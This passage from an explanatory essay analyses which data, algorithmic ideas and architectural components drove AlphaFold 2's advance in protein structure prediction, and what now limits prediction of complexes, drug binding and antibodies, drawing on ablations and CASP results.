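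Jumper and colleagues tested the design without self-distillation, but they show the drop in accuracy only as a point on a chart. seongokryu, a researcher who blogs about protein models, counts self-distillation among the most important components in that test. But Jumper and colleagues also state that the network reaches high accuracy when trained on the PDB alone, and OpenFold reached 0.81 with 10,000 chains and no self-distillation. Most of AlphaFold 2's improvement over AlphaFold 1 therefore probably didn't depend on self-distillation.

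Later models may depend more on predicted structures. When the developers of SeedFold, a later structure predictor, removed them partway through training, accuracy dropped immediately, according to seongokryu's survey of the field's data. The sudden change could itself have caused the drop, so this is weaker evidence than a training run without predicted structures would provide.

AlphaFold 2 had a second way to learn from sequences, a fill-in-the-blank exercise. During training, DeepMind hid or altered some entries in each alignment and made the network predict the originals. This taught the network which positions vary together, without anyone specifying a formula for coevolution. The exercise used the same proteins as the rest of the training, so it got more out of the existing data.

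### How many relatives a protein needs

Later methods worked with shallower alignments. PSICOV required one distinct cluster of sequences per residue, or 250 for a protein of 250 residues. Buchan and Jones found in 2016 that their predictor did adequately with more than 200 effective sequences. In 2018, the precision of Wu and colleagues' network kept rising until the alignment had about 550 effective sequences. AlphaFold 2 needs only about 30 to 100.

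These thresholds are for slightly different tasks, because the earlier programs predicted contacts and AlphaFold 2 predicts whole structures. The groups also counted sequences differently. Buchan and Jones treated sequences as near-duplicates if they were more than about 62% identical, as did Wu and colleagues, while DeepMind set the limit at 80%. DeepMind's method gives a higher count for the same alignment, so the number of sequences needed probably fell by more than these figures show.

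Contact predictors in general became less dependent on deep alignments. Pearce and Zhang report that the best precision barely changed, from 74.4% in 2018 to 75.1% in 2020, but depended much less on the number of effective sequences. Jumper and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold 2 needs the alignment mainly to find the rough fold in its early layers and can then refine the details largely without the alignment.

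Their test of the metagenomic databases fits this explanation. Without BFD and MGnify, accuracy hardly changed for most proteins, but a few lost more than 20 GDT points, presumably because they were left with fewer than about 30 sequences. The average loss was 6 points, much smaller than AlphaFold 2's 26-point lead on the hardest targets, although the loss on those targets alone may have been greater. Even without the two databases, AlphaFold 2 would probably have beaten groups that had them.

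AlphaFold 2 does poorly on natural proteins that have no known relatives, and when given only a single sequence, it is about as accurate as other deep-learning programs of its time. Artificial proteins are a partial exception. They have no evolutionary history, but couteiral notes that AlphaFold 2 often predicts them well, because their designers choose unusually regular folds that are easy to find.

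AlphaFold 2 therefore needed sequences, but they were not what was missing in 2018. For many proteins, there had probably been enough for years. If 78% of the proteins in one test set already met PSICOV's demanding standard in 2011, even more would have had the 30 to 100 effective sequences that AlphaFold 2 needs. DeepMind's design might have worked on most of these proteins with that year's databases, though confirming this would require retraining it on old alignments.

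It is less likely that anyone would have found the design in 2011. Researchers had known about coevolution since the 1990s, but most had little reason to build on it while predictions based on it failed on nearly every hard target. Alignments with more sequences made the approach work well enough on enough proteins to attract the groups whose methods AlphaFold 1 extended. The databases may have helped as much by showing researchers which approach was worth pursuing as by improving the predictions.

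## The algorithmic ideas and what each was worth

Almost every method that raised free modelling scores after 2012 got more information out of the sequences of related proteins. Direct coupling analysis removed a false signal that had spoiled earlier attempts. Deep networks borrowed from image recognition then reduced the errors in the result, and AlphaFold 1 turned it into an energy function that a simple program could minimise. AlphaFold 2 replaced most of this with a network of many new parts. For most of these parts, removing one alone seems to lower the score by only a few points. University researchers who knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2 built a program that scored about 22 points lower on hard proteins, while others who had the full description almost matched AlphaFold 2.

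### Correlated mutations

Suppose a positively charged lysine (K) sits against a negatively charged glutamate (E) in a folded protein. If a mutation turns the lysine into a glutamate, the two residues repel each other and the protein becomes less stable. A second mutation, turning the original glutamate into a lysine, restores the stability. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026) explains that natural selection favours such compensating mutations, so over millions of years the two columns of the alignment come to vary together.

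Four invented sequences are enough to show the pattern:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence A | K | A | E | G |
| Sequence B | K | S | E | G |
| Sequence C | E | A | K | G |
| Sequence D | E | S | K | G |

Positions 1 and 3 always carry opposite charges, so anyone who knows one of them knows the other. Position 2 varies too, but independently of position 1. A standard measure of this is mutual information:

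M = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a) and p(b) are the frequencies of each amino acid in its own column, and p(a, b) is how often the two occur together. The result is 1 bit for positions 1 and 3, and 0 bits for positions 1 and 2. Because position 4 never changes, the calculation can't show which positions touch it.

Four sequences are very weak evidence. If two unrelated columns each contained two Ks and two Es, they would line up perfectly a third of the time by chance, and a protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of columns. The pattern could also come from shared ancestry. If A and B come from two mammals and C and D from two yeasts, a single old mutation in each column could have produced it.

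### Direct coupling analysis

More sequences reduce the effect of chance, but they don't remove the correlation between two positions that each touch a third. Suppose a fifth position touches position 3 but lies far from position 1. Like position 1, it needs the opposite charge to position 3, so both are K, K, E, E in the four sequences. Positions 1 and 5 then share a full bit of information without touching.

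In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi dismisses the contact predictors of the 1990s as overly simple statistical models that didn't succeed. Methods that could separate direct from indirect correlation appeared around 2011. The best-known, direct coupling analysis, fits a formula from the physics of magnets, the Potts model, to the whole alignment at once:

P(a₁, …, a_L) = (1/Z) × exp[ Σᵢ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ]

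P is the probability of a complete sequence of L residues. hᵢ(a) is high if amino acid a is common at position i regardless of the residues at other positions. The coupling Jᵢⱼ(a, b) is high if a at position i directly makes b at position j more likely, and vice versa. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program fits all the h and J values together so that the model reproduces the frequencies of single residues and of pairs in the real alignment.

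In a hypothetical large alignment of one protein family, each position has either the letter it has in sequence A or one alternative. Two positions are "in step" in a sequence when both match sequence A or both differ from it. If positions 1 and 3 are in step in 90% of sequences, and so are positions 3 and 5, then positions 1 and 5 will be in step in 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), only because each tends to vary with position 3.

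| Pair | Touching? | Sequences in step | Fitted coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | yes | 90% | 1.10 |
| 3 and 5 | yes | 90% | 1.10 |
| 1 and 5 | no | 82% | 0 |

Ranking pairs by correlation would put the false pair, positions 1 and 5, above a real contact whose positions were in step only 75% of the time. The Potts model gives the false pair a coupling of zero, because the other two couplings already predict that positions 1 and 5 will be in step 82% of the time. If they were in step more often than that, the model would give them a nonzero coupling.

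With 20 amino acids plus a symbol for gaps, the model needs 21 × 21 = 441 coupling values for each pair of positions, or about 2.2 million for a protein of 100 residues. A few hundred sequences can't determine that many, so programs penalise large couplings unless the data strongly support them. No computer can evaluate Z exactly either, because it is a sum over 21¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so researchers use approximations. PSICOV, for example, inverts a table of how the columns vary together.

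AlQuraishi calls this first generation of methods a substantial breakthrough. By his figures, free modelling scores rose by about 20 points between 2012 and 2016, as the methods spread. The statistical methods contributed at most that much, because the sequence databases were also growing and the first neural networks had arrived by 2016.

### Contact maps as images

Direct coupling analysis estimates a coupling strength for every pair of residues, but it doesn't use information about what protein structures look like. Real contacts form patterns. If two stretches of a chain run side by side in opposite directions and residue 10 touches residue 50, then 11 probably touches 49 and 12 probably touches 48. On a contact map, a grid with a row and a column for each residue, these contacts form a diagonal line. A strong coupling with no other strong couplings near it on the map is more likely to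 be noise.

In 2016, Jinbo Xu's group produced what AlQuraishi considers the first major system to exploit such patterns. It used a deep residual network, a design from image recognition. Each layer scans the grid of couplings through a small window and adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Adding corrections in this way makes it possible to train many layers. With a 3 × 3 window, each layer extends the network's reach by one residue in every direction, so after 60 layers a prediction can draw on couplings 60 residues away.

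AlQuraishi writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that Xu's 2016 paper is the closest the field has come to the moment in 2012 when deep learning first beat older methods at image recognition. The best measure of what networks like Xu's were worth comes from Wu and colleagues, whose deep network used the same kind of information and design as Xu's. On proteins from the 2018 round, it predicted contacts with precision 19 points higher than a standard coevolution program's.

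A few weeks before the 2018 results came out, Xu posted a further improvement that predicted distances instead of contacts. A contact map records only whether two residues lie within about 8 Å of each other, so pairs 9 Å and 40 Å apart look the same. For each pair, Xu's network gave the probability of each distance range. His group kept the most likely range and passed it to an existing program that builds a structure to fit a list of distances. Some people in the field expected him to win the round.

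### Distances turned into an energy

AlphaFold 1 took the same kind of input as Xu's system and also predicted a probability for each distance range. AlQuraishi believes the two groups had the idea independently. DeepMind kept all the probabilities, though, and converted them into an energy:

E = Σ −ln [ p(d) / p₀(d) ], summed over all pairs of residues

Here p(d) is the predicted probability that a pair of residues is a distance d apart, and p₀(d) is a background probability for residue pairs in general. With invented numbers for one pair:

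| Distance | Predicted probability | Background probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Å | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 |
| 12 Å | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 20 Å | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.61 |

Correcting for the background matters because most residue pairs in a protein are far apart, so a prediction of 20 Å gives little information about a particular pair. AlQuraishi was surprised by how much this correction helped. Joining the values into a smooth curve gives the energy a slope at every distance, so a program can start from a rough shape and follow the slopes downhill to a fold that fits all the pairs reasonably well. DeepMind also added predicted angles along the backbone and a conventional physics term.

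Older energy formulas, such as Rosetta's, had to serve every protein, and their landscapes were full of false minima. AlphaFold 1 used each protein's own alignment to produce a separate formula with a much smoother landscape. DeepMind began with a more elaborate search that assembled fragments, and learned only halfway through the 2018 round that simple downhill minimisation was good enough.

This method put AlphaFold 1 six points ahead of the runner-up on the hardest targets in 2018. *Before and after AlphaFold2*, a review of the field, reports summed Z-scores for free modelling of 52.8 for AlphaFold 1 and 36.6 for second place. AlphaFold 1 also scored well on template-based targets without using templates.

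AlQuraishi credited about half of the improvement to these simple ideas and half to the sophisticated engineering of the distance-predicting network. Taken literally, his estimate makes each worth about nine points of the 18-point gain since 2016, or about three points of the six-point lead. It was an expert's guess, made soon after the conference without an experiment to support it.

His comparison with the other leading groups is more informative. Yang Zhang's laboratory came second with old-style contacts and a very good program for folding the chain. Xu had distances and a simple folding program. AlQuraishi thought that academics would probably have combined the two approaches by 2020, with a result less elegant than AlphaFold 1 but perhaps about as accurate. He also reasoned that if half the gain came from simple ideas, other groups should improve quickly. They did, and the runner-up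 in 2020 scored about 61, three points above AlphaFold 1. That fits his estimate, but the same improvement would be expected if the engineering had been easy to copy.

### The parts of AlphaFold 2

Most teams in 2018 had adapted networks designed for images. In an interview that TBPN Digest (2025) summarises, Jumper says DeepMind then treated protein structure as a machine-learning research problem of its own and rebuilt the core components for it. This removed much of the old sequence of steps.

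**The raw alignment.** AlphaFold 2 gives its network the aligned sequences themselves, whereas earlier systems gave theirs only coupling strengths computed from the alignment. The network maintains one table with an entry for every residue of every aligned sequence, and another, called the pair table, with an entry for every pair of residues. It updates the first table by attention, which computes how relevant each entry is to each of the others and combines them accordingly. One form of attention runs along each sequence, and another runs down each column, comparing the same position across related sequences.

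AlQuraishi lists several likely advantages. The network can learn to ignore sequences that the search included by mistake. It can use correlations among three or more positions, which a list of pairwise couplings leaves out. It may also use the many related sequences that are often available for a single domain, even when few cover the whole chain.

An operation called the outer product mean passes information from the alignment to the pair table. For positions i and j, the network multiplies every feature of i by every feature of j within each sequence, then averages the results over all the sequences. If the features were the letters in the four-sequence example, the average for positions 1 and 3 would be one half for K with E and one half for E with K. Coevolution methods have always started from these counts, but AlphaFold 2 learns which features to count. According to Jumper and colleagues,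 earlier work applied the operation once, whereas AlphaFold 2 applies it in all 48 blocks of its main network. The pair table in turn influences the attention along each sequence, so a better estimate of the geometry changes how the network processes the alignment.

**Triangles.** Three residues form a triangle, and no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together. If residue i is 6 Å from k, and k is 7 Å from j, then i and j are at most 13 Å apart. AlphaFold 2 has two operations that update the entry for i and j by going through every third residue k. One is a form of attention. The other is cheaper and, in simplified form, looks like this:

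new entry(i, j) = old entry(i, j) + Σₖ A(i, k) × B(j, k)

A and B are features computed from the pair table. The formula makes the relevant pairs easy to combine but doesn't enforce the triangle rule; the network learns the geometry from examples. AlQuraishi, who had been among those trying to impose such rules mathematically, came to see DeepMind's approach as a general lesson in how to put expert knowledge into a network.

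**Training to coordinates.** AlphaFold 1's network predicted distances and a separate program then built the structure, so the network never learned from errors in the final structure. The predicted distances could also contradict one another. For example, no three residues can be 5, 5 and 14 Å apart. AlphaFold 2's network produces the atoms' coordinates itself, and training uses the error in those coordinates to adjust every part of the network. Its last stage treats each residue as a small rigid body that can move and turn freely, temporarily ignoring the chain that links them. All parts of the structure can then improve at once, because moving one residue doesn't move the others.

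To calculate the training error, the program lines up the predicted and true structures on each residue in turn, measures how far every atom is from its true position, and caps large errors.

**Recycling** feeds AlphaFold 2's output back into the network up to three times, so a protein can pass through 4 × 48 = 192 blocks. Jumper and colleagues read out the structure after each block to see how it developed. For LmrP, a bacterial transport protein, the network found the right fold within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a coronavirus protein with few known relatives, it kept rearranging the structure almost to the end.

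Some of these ideas had already been tried in other systems without producing a leap. Before the 2018 round of CASP, AlQuraishi and a group led by John Ingraham had each built a network that was trained all the way to coordinates. Neither network could compete with the leading methods, at least partly because both used much less evolutionary information. AlQuraishi entered his in the 2018 round, and it did poorly. Training to coordinates therefore did little for those systems, though it may contribute more to AlphaFold 2.

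### Removing one part at a time

To find out what mattered, Jumper and colleagues retrained the network without particular components. They compared each version with the average of three normal training runs, on 87 domains from the 2020 round and 2,261 newer chains that had no good template. They plotted the losses on a chart and didn't list the values, but they and others have given figures for some of the changes:

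| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| No equivariance (respect for rotations in space) | 2 to 3 GDT points lower |
| No templates, for proteins with deep alignments | Perhaps 1 or 2 points lower on average |
| No final clean-up with a physics program | No change |

The first figure is Jumper's and the second is Hayduk's rough estimate. Filling the 30-point gap between AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2 would take a dozen ideas worth 2.5 points each. In his Nobel slides, Jumper likewise credits all the parts. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi counts the equivalent of six or seven solid machine-learning papers in the design.

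He was surprised that removing equivariance hurt accuracy so little. In December 2020, working from DeepMind's brief presentation, he had ranked refinement by an equivariant network third among the system's four main advances. In the published tests, AlphaFold 2 did nearly as well without invariant point attention, the component that provided equivariance, as long as it kept recycling. Removing both lowered accuracy considerably, especially for proteins with few relatives.

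Either one can therefore make up for much of the loss of the other, as with the two large sequence databases, so removing them one at a time makes both look minor. AlQuraishi also says that AlphaFold 2 does almost as well without recycling if it keeps invariant point attention. A reader objected in the comments that the chart shows a large drop. Jumper and colleagues' statement that recycling contributes markedly to accuracy supports the objection.

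The two triangle operations overlap in the same way. Jumper and colleagues found that networks with only one of them still produced accurate structures, though networks with both did better. Hayes and Krishnan (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, found something similar in OpenFold. They skipped individual operations throughout the trained network and measured accuracy on 154 proteins. Skipping triangle attention made little difference for most of the proteins, while the effect of skipping triangle multiplication varied widely. Accuracy was poor when both were skipped.

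Their other results show how far such a test can mislead. Skipping the "transition" layers caused the largest losses in TM-score, which measures how well two structures agree overall on a scale from 0 to 1. The median losses were 0.77 and 0.83, a total failure. But these are ordinary feed-forward layers of a kind found in every transformer, and DeepMind didn't invent them. Hayes and Krishnan didn't retrain the network, so the remaining layers received input unlike anything they had been trained on. A retrained network might have compensated for the missing layers. A large loss therefore shows that the finished system relies on a part, but not that the part was a valuable idea.

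The tests count against the theory that one clever component produced the leap. They can't rule out one clever principle, because several components may implement the same one. AlQuraishi thinks the unifying theme is the free flow of information between parts of the network, above all between the alignment and the geometry. The outer product mean, the pair table's influence on attention, and recycling all contribute to that flow, so removing one leaves the others in place. This principle is so broad that it's hard to tell whether it is an insight or a description of good engineering. Either way, AlphaFold 2's leap came partly from many improvements arriving in a single CASP entry.

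### Rebuilding it from an outline

DeepMind disclosed its main ideas months before it published its method, which created a useful natural experiment. Its presentation in December 2020 gave almost no detail, and AlQuraishi complained that it "barely resembled a methods talk". David Baker's laboratory, which had come second in that round, set out to build something similar and released RoseTTAFold by the summer of 2021, before DeepMind's method was published. The program processes sequences, pairs of residues and three-dimensional coordinates side by side and passes information among them.

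*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 on the same tests. On 70 whole proteins from CASP's 2020 round, RoseTTAFold had a mean GDT_TS of 56.2 and AlphaFold 2 had 78.3. On 183 generally easier proteins, the scores were 71.5 and 84.4. AlphaFold 2's score on the 2020 proteins is below its official result partly because CASP scores each domain separately, and predicting a whole chain correctly is harder.

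In 2023, with DeepMind's paper and code available, the Baker laboratory released RoseTTAFold2. It scored 74.0 on the harder 2020 proteins, closing four fifths of the 22-point gap. On the easier set it scored 84.5, closing the gap completely. RoseTTAFold2 also benefited from two more years of work and newer data, so the published details don't explain all of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues' tests don't include the academic programs of 2020, so they can't show what share of AlphaFold 2's gain RoseTTAFold achieved with only the outline. AlQuraishi warns against treating RoseTTAFold's improvement over the laboratory's previous program as the normal pace of academic research, because by then the laboratory knew what DeepMind had done. He adds that even the academic progress from 2018 to 2020 owed a lot to the first AlphaFold. By 2021 researchers also knew, for the first time, that the problem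 could be solved, which makes it easier to spend a year on a difficult design.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested the complete method by training OpenFold on 44 GPUs, and it came within a point of AlphaFold 2. A full training run takes 50,000 A100-hours by couteiral's estimate, which would be about 47 days on 44 of those chips. A well-funded university group could afford that, and the OpenFold team didn't have to repeat DeepMind's failed experiments.

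The written design is also fairly compact. Hayduk has since reproduced about 95% of it in roughly 8,000 lines of teaching code, compared with about 50,000 in DeepMind's own version. In a demonstration, a laptop fits a small version of the network to one short protein in half a minute, to within about 2 Å. Fitting a known structure is much easier than predicting a new one, so this tests whether the code works, not how well it predicts. Still, it is hard to argue that AlphaFold 2 was difficult to build once somebody knew what to build. The same laboratories, with much the same data and computers, did far better as soon as they had the design, so in 2020 they mainly lacked the ideas.

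### SimpleFold and the parts that proved replaceable

Apple's SimpleFold, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best reason to doubt that AlphaFold 2's specialised parts were necessary. It has no alignment, pair table, triangle operations or built-in treatment of rotation. Its network consists of standard transformer blocks, much like those in text-to-image programs.

Wang and colleagues train it by mixing a real structure x with random noise ε:

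xₜ = t × x + (1 − t) × ε

At t = 0 the atoms are at random positions, ε, and at t = 1 they are at their correct positions, x. Given a mixture of the two and the protein's sequence, the network learns to predict the direction in which each atom should move, x − ε. To predict the structure of a new protein, it starts from random positions and moves the atoms step by step in the predicted directions. The developers rotate the training structures at random so that the network learns to handle proteins in any orientation.

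The largest version has 3 billion parameters, and its scores look respectable beside those of more specialised systems. This table gives mean GDT_TS in Wang and colleagues' tests. ESMFold replaces the alignment with a protein language model, a network trained to fill in missing residues in millions of sequences. AlphaFlow and ESMFlow are versions of AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold that other researchers retrained to generate a range of possible structures instead of one best structure.

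| System | Evolutionary information | Pair and triangle parts | Output | 2020 CASP proteins | Easier proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | Yes | One answer | 78.3 | 84.4 |
| AlphaFlow | Alignment | Yes | A range | 66.1 | 80.8 |
| ESMFold | Language model | Yes | One answer | 62.2 | 82.6 |
| ESMFlow | Language model | Yes | A range | 53.9 | 77.4 |
| SimpleFold | Language model | No | A range | 63.9 | 80.2 |

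SimpleFold trails AlphaFold 2 by 14 points on the hard proteins, but its lack of triangle parts may not be the cause. ESMFold has those parts and scores slightly lower than SimpleFold. ESMFlow, which like SimpleFold generates a range of structures and draws on a similar language model, scores 10 points lower than SimpleFold. The drops from AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFlow and from ESMFold to ESMFlow suggest that generating a range is itself a handicap on a test with only one correct answer. So a general-purpose network without the pair and triangle parts can match a system that has them, provided that neither uses alignments.

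SimpleFold needed a lot of scale to do this. Its smallest version, with 100 million parameters, scored 51.3 on the hard proteins, and a version with 1.6 billion, trained on the same roughly two million structures, scored 63.0. A version nearly twice that size, trained on four times as many structures, had a mean score only 0.9 points higher and a slightly lower median.

The model also depended on the systems it might seem to make unnecessary. Its largest version was trained on roughly 9 million structures, of which about 160,000 came from experiments. The other 98% were predictions from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, which both contain the specialised parts. Training a model to reproduce an accurate system's predictions is much easier than training it to be accurate from a small archive. In 2018 there was no set of 9 million reliable predictions to train on, and measuring that many structures at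 $100,000 each would have cost $900 billion.

SimpleFold therefore shows that the triangle operations aren't the only way to reach a given accuracy. They look more like a way to need less data, which was valuable when experimental structures were the only ones available and matters less now that millions of predicted structures are free to download. Nobody could have trained SimpleFold in 2018, so its success doesn't show that scale would have been sufficient then.

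### How much of AlphaFold 2 was coevolution

couteiral's account, that AlphaFold 2 was the end of a decade's slow progress on one idea, has good evidence behind it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the systems that use alignments beat their language-model counterparts on hard proteins by 16 points (AlphaFold 2 over ESMFold) and 12 points (AlphaFlow over ESMFlow). These systems differ in other ways too, and language models pick up some coevolution of their own from the sequences they learn from, so the comparison isn't clean. On the easier proteins the advantage is only two to three points.

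Hayes and Krishnan found the same dependence inside the network. Of the three kinds of attention they tested, the one that compares related proteins column by column mattered most. When they kept that one and skipped the other two, the median protein's TM-score fell by only 0.09.

But every serious competitor in 2020 also used coevolution, and the best of them scored about 61 on the hardest targets. Alignments and the previous decade's methods were therefore enough to reach that level. AlphaFold 2 scored 26 points higher because it made better use of the same kind of information and because of what its network had learned about protein geometry. If the field had been about to solve the problem anyway, academics would have been only a year or two behind. A friend of AlQuraishi's did guess two years, but AlQuraishi first said ten and settled on five or six after reading the method. The runner-up's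 rate of progress gives an estimate close to his final one.

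## Which input limits prediction of complexes, drugs and antibodies

Different inputs seem to limit drug prediction and antibody prediction. Models place a drug molecule well when it resembles one in a known structure but often badly otherwise, which suggests a shortage of varied structures. Antibody predictions have improved a great deal since 2024, even though the leading open models were trained on experimental structures no newer than those used for AlphaFold 3. Compute, the predicted structures used in training, and network design all changed over that period, and the published comparisons don't separate their effects.

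Complexes, drugs and antibodies offer a new test of what limits prediction, because money became plentiful after 2020 while the most useful information ran short. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, has raised about $2.6 billion, according to Carlos Outeiral, who writes online as couteiral. Xaira started with $1 billion, and Chai Discovery recently raised $400 million. These companies could have bought bigger computers if that were all the field needed.

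Coevolutionary information is the scarce input. Drug molecules provide none because they don't evolve. Antibodies provide almost none because immune cells make new ones by shuffling and mutating their antibody genes, so an antibody and its antigen, the molecule it binds, have no long history of evolving together.

### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind published in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with one another and with DNA, RNA and drug molecules. Its main network, the Pairformer, replaced the part of AlphaFold 2 that reread the alignment in every block. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* describes the Pairformer as not relying on coevolution, but AlphaFold 3 as a whole still uses coevolution. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes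 OpenDDE, an open program with a very similar layout. Four of its blocks read the alignment, and 48 Pairformer blocks then refine the pair table.

AlphaFold 3 builds the final structure by diffusion. Like SimpleFold, it starts from random atom positions, which differ in each run, so a user can generate many candidate structures for one complex and keep the one the program rates highest.

In couteiral's view, the new architecture kept the same underlying idea. Within a year, other companies and university groups had built several near-replicas, which he estimates were about 90% of the way to the original.

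### CASP results from 2022 to 2026

The largest gain on complexes came before AlphaFold 3. In *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) count a complex as a success if at least one submitted model scores above 0.5 on all four measures of agreement with the experimental structure. CASP's entrants succeeded on 31% of complexes in 2020 and 90% (37 of 41) in 2022. The main reason was AlphaFold-Multimer, which DeepMind made by retraining a design close to AlphaFold 2's on complexes. Even before that, couteiral recalls, users found within days of AlphaFold 2's release that it would predict a pair of proteins if they entered both sequences as one, with a large gap between them. So the 2022 gain came mostly from extending AlphaFold 2's success to a related problem where coevolution still helps.

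In 2024 the gains were much smaller, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that "things seem to have stalled". The table compares the two rounds.

| Category | 2022 round (CASP15) | 2024 round (CASP16) |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | Slightly better than 2020 | Almost no further gain |
| Protein complexes | Success on 90% of targets, up from 31% | Average contact score about 0.8 out of 1, slightly up |
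| Antibody complexes | A few successes | Best group right on just over 60% of 8 targets |
| Position of a drug molecule | Small pilot, few real drug candidates | Best entrant 0.69 out of 1; AlphaFold 3 scored 0.80 |
| Strength of a drug's binding | Not tested | Rank correlation 0.42 at best; practical ceiling about 0.73 |
| RNA | Deep learning not yet effective | No improvement; poor without a template |

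Prediction of single proteins stalled because little was left to gain. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that entrants found the correct fold for every target. Complexes left more room for improvement, since even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold 3 and heavy sampling produced most of the modest gain on complexes.

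The drug figures come from *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* (Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025). The position score measures how well a model reproduces the distances between the drug and the atoms of its binding pocket. AlphaFold 3 did not compete, and no suitable version was public at the time of the round, but the assessors ran it themselves for comparison. The test was narrow, because 189 of the 229 complexes involved a single enzyme, autotaxin. Kryshtafovych and colleagues put AlphaFold 3's median error at just over 1 Å, roughly the accuracy a chemist would want when choosing the next compound to make, but some bad failures raised the average to nearly 2 Å.

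Predictions of binding strength were much worse. Kendall's τ, the rank correlation in the table, is 1 if a method puts every pair of molecules in the right order and 0 if it does no better than guessing. The best method scored 0.42, which means it ordered about 71% of pairs correctly. Even a perfect method would order only about 86% correctly, because the measurements have errors.

CASP17 gave antibodies their own category in 2026. The organisers call immune complexes "a major failure area for current deep learning methods" in *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026). Two reporters at the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 杨 (2026), gave an early account of the results in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. A joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including immune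 complexes and the overall ranking for complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel on a supercomputer, then scores the candidates and picks one. The article relies on the supercomputing centre for its information and gives ranks without scores, so it doesn't show whether antibody prediction became more accurate or this team only did better than the others.

### The coevolution ceiling

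Entrants did far worse on antibodies than on other complexes in 2024. DockQ scores the quality of an interface from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.23 counts as acceptable and anything above 0.8 as high quality. Zhang and colleagues list the 95th-percentile score for each target, which shows roughly what the strongest submissions achieved. The median of these scores is about 0.7 for the 32 ordinary complexes and about 0.2 for the eight with antibodies or nanobodies (small antibodies from animals such as llamas). Two complexes between a viral protein and a human one, which have had less time to evolve together, scored in between, at 0.54 and 0.66. The antibody and nanobody sample is small, though, and two of its eight targets scored around 0.9.

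couteiral goes further and argues that coevolution imposes "a hard ceiling". He thinks the models have learned the family history of proteins and very little physics. Among his evidence is a test on CDK2, an enzyme that binds the small molecule ATP. Researchers changed every residue in the binding pocket to glycine, which has no real side chain, so the groups that had held ATP in place were gone. AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all put ATP exactly where it had been. The researchers then filled the pocket with bulky phenylalanines, and the models still put ATP there, on top of other atoms.

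This is good evidence that the models identify the enzyme and reproduce ATP's usual position, but weaker evidence that they fail because of a missing idea. The programs have to place the molecule somewhere, even if it wouldn't bind at all. They were also trained on an archive of drugs and proteins that did bind, with hardly any examples of pockets that had stopped working. A model with the same design might do better if it were trained on thousands of such failures.

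Physics is couteiral's preferred remedy, but the first attempts have only partly worked. Boltz-2 steers its predictions away from physically impossible arrangements. This reduces overlaps between atoms, but couteiral says the model still places a molecule in a pocket made only of glycine.

A group called kozakovvajda did better on antibodies in 2024 with docking, an older method that tries one protein against another in many positions and scores the fit. It was right on five of the eight targets (over 60%). With so few targets, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also can't tell how much docking helped, because the group generated a very large number of candidates and refined them with versions of AlphaFold.

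Antibodies are also the main evidence against a hard ceiling on accuracy. Hua and colleagues tested several programs on 164 recently released antibody complexes. A preview version of OpenFold3 predicted 21.9% of the interfaces acceptably, compared with 50.0% for Protenix-v1, ByteDance's open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, 51.0% for ESMFold2 and 66.4% for OpenDDE. All four used AlphaFold 3's cutoff of September 2021 for experimental training data. Accuracy therefore tripled from OpenFold3 to OpenDDE with no help from newer structures and little from coevolution between antibody and antigen.

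couteiral accepts that antibodies are an exception. He thinks AlphaFold 3 has learned enough about which arrangements are stable to find the right one when there are few to choose from, as when a designer fixes most of the antibody and leaves only a few loops open.

### Too few kinds of drug complex

The case that data is the limiting input is strongest for drug molecules. All but one of the drug complexes in the 2024 round scored between 0.3 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, for similarity to something already in the PDB. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which performance fell dramatically on novel complexes. The exception in the 2024 round, a late addition called WDR55, had a similarity of zero. One of 30 groups predicted it accurately, but that could be luck.

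RNA shows a similar pattern. The PDB adds roughly 12,000 entries a year, but only 116 of those released in 2024 were RNA-only structures. The organisers think this shortage of RNA structures is the most likely reason that deep learning has failed at predicting them.

Drug chemistry also needs unusually dense data, because tiny changes to a molecule matter. In an example from couteiral, two molecules from one drug programme differ by a single methyl group (one carbon atom and its hydrogens), yet one is 250 times as potent as the other. No archive can cover all of the perhaps 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, so a model needs many sets of near-identical molecules to learn what such changes do.

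OpenBind, based at Britain's national synchrotron, plans to supply data of this kind. It aims to produce 500,000 structures of proteins with bound molecules in five years, each with a measurement of binding strength. That is nearly twice the size of the whole PDB, and at full scale it means about 2,000 structures a week. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes an early release in August 2026 with 717 new structures, which is less than three days' output at the planned rate.

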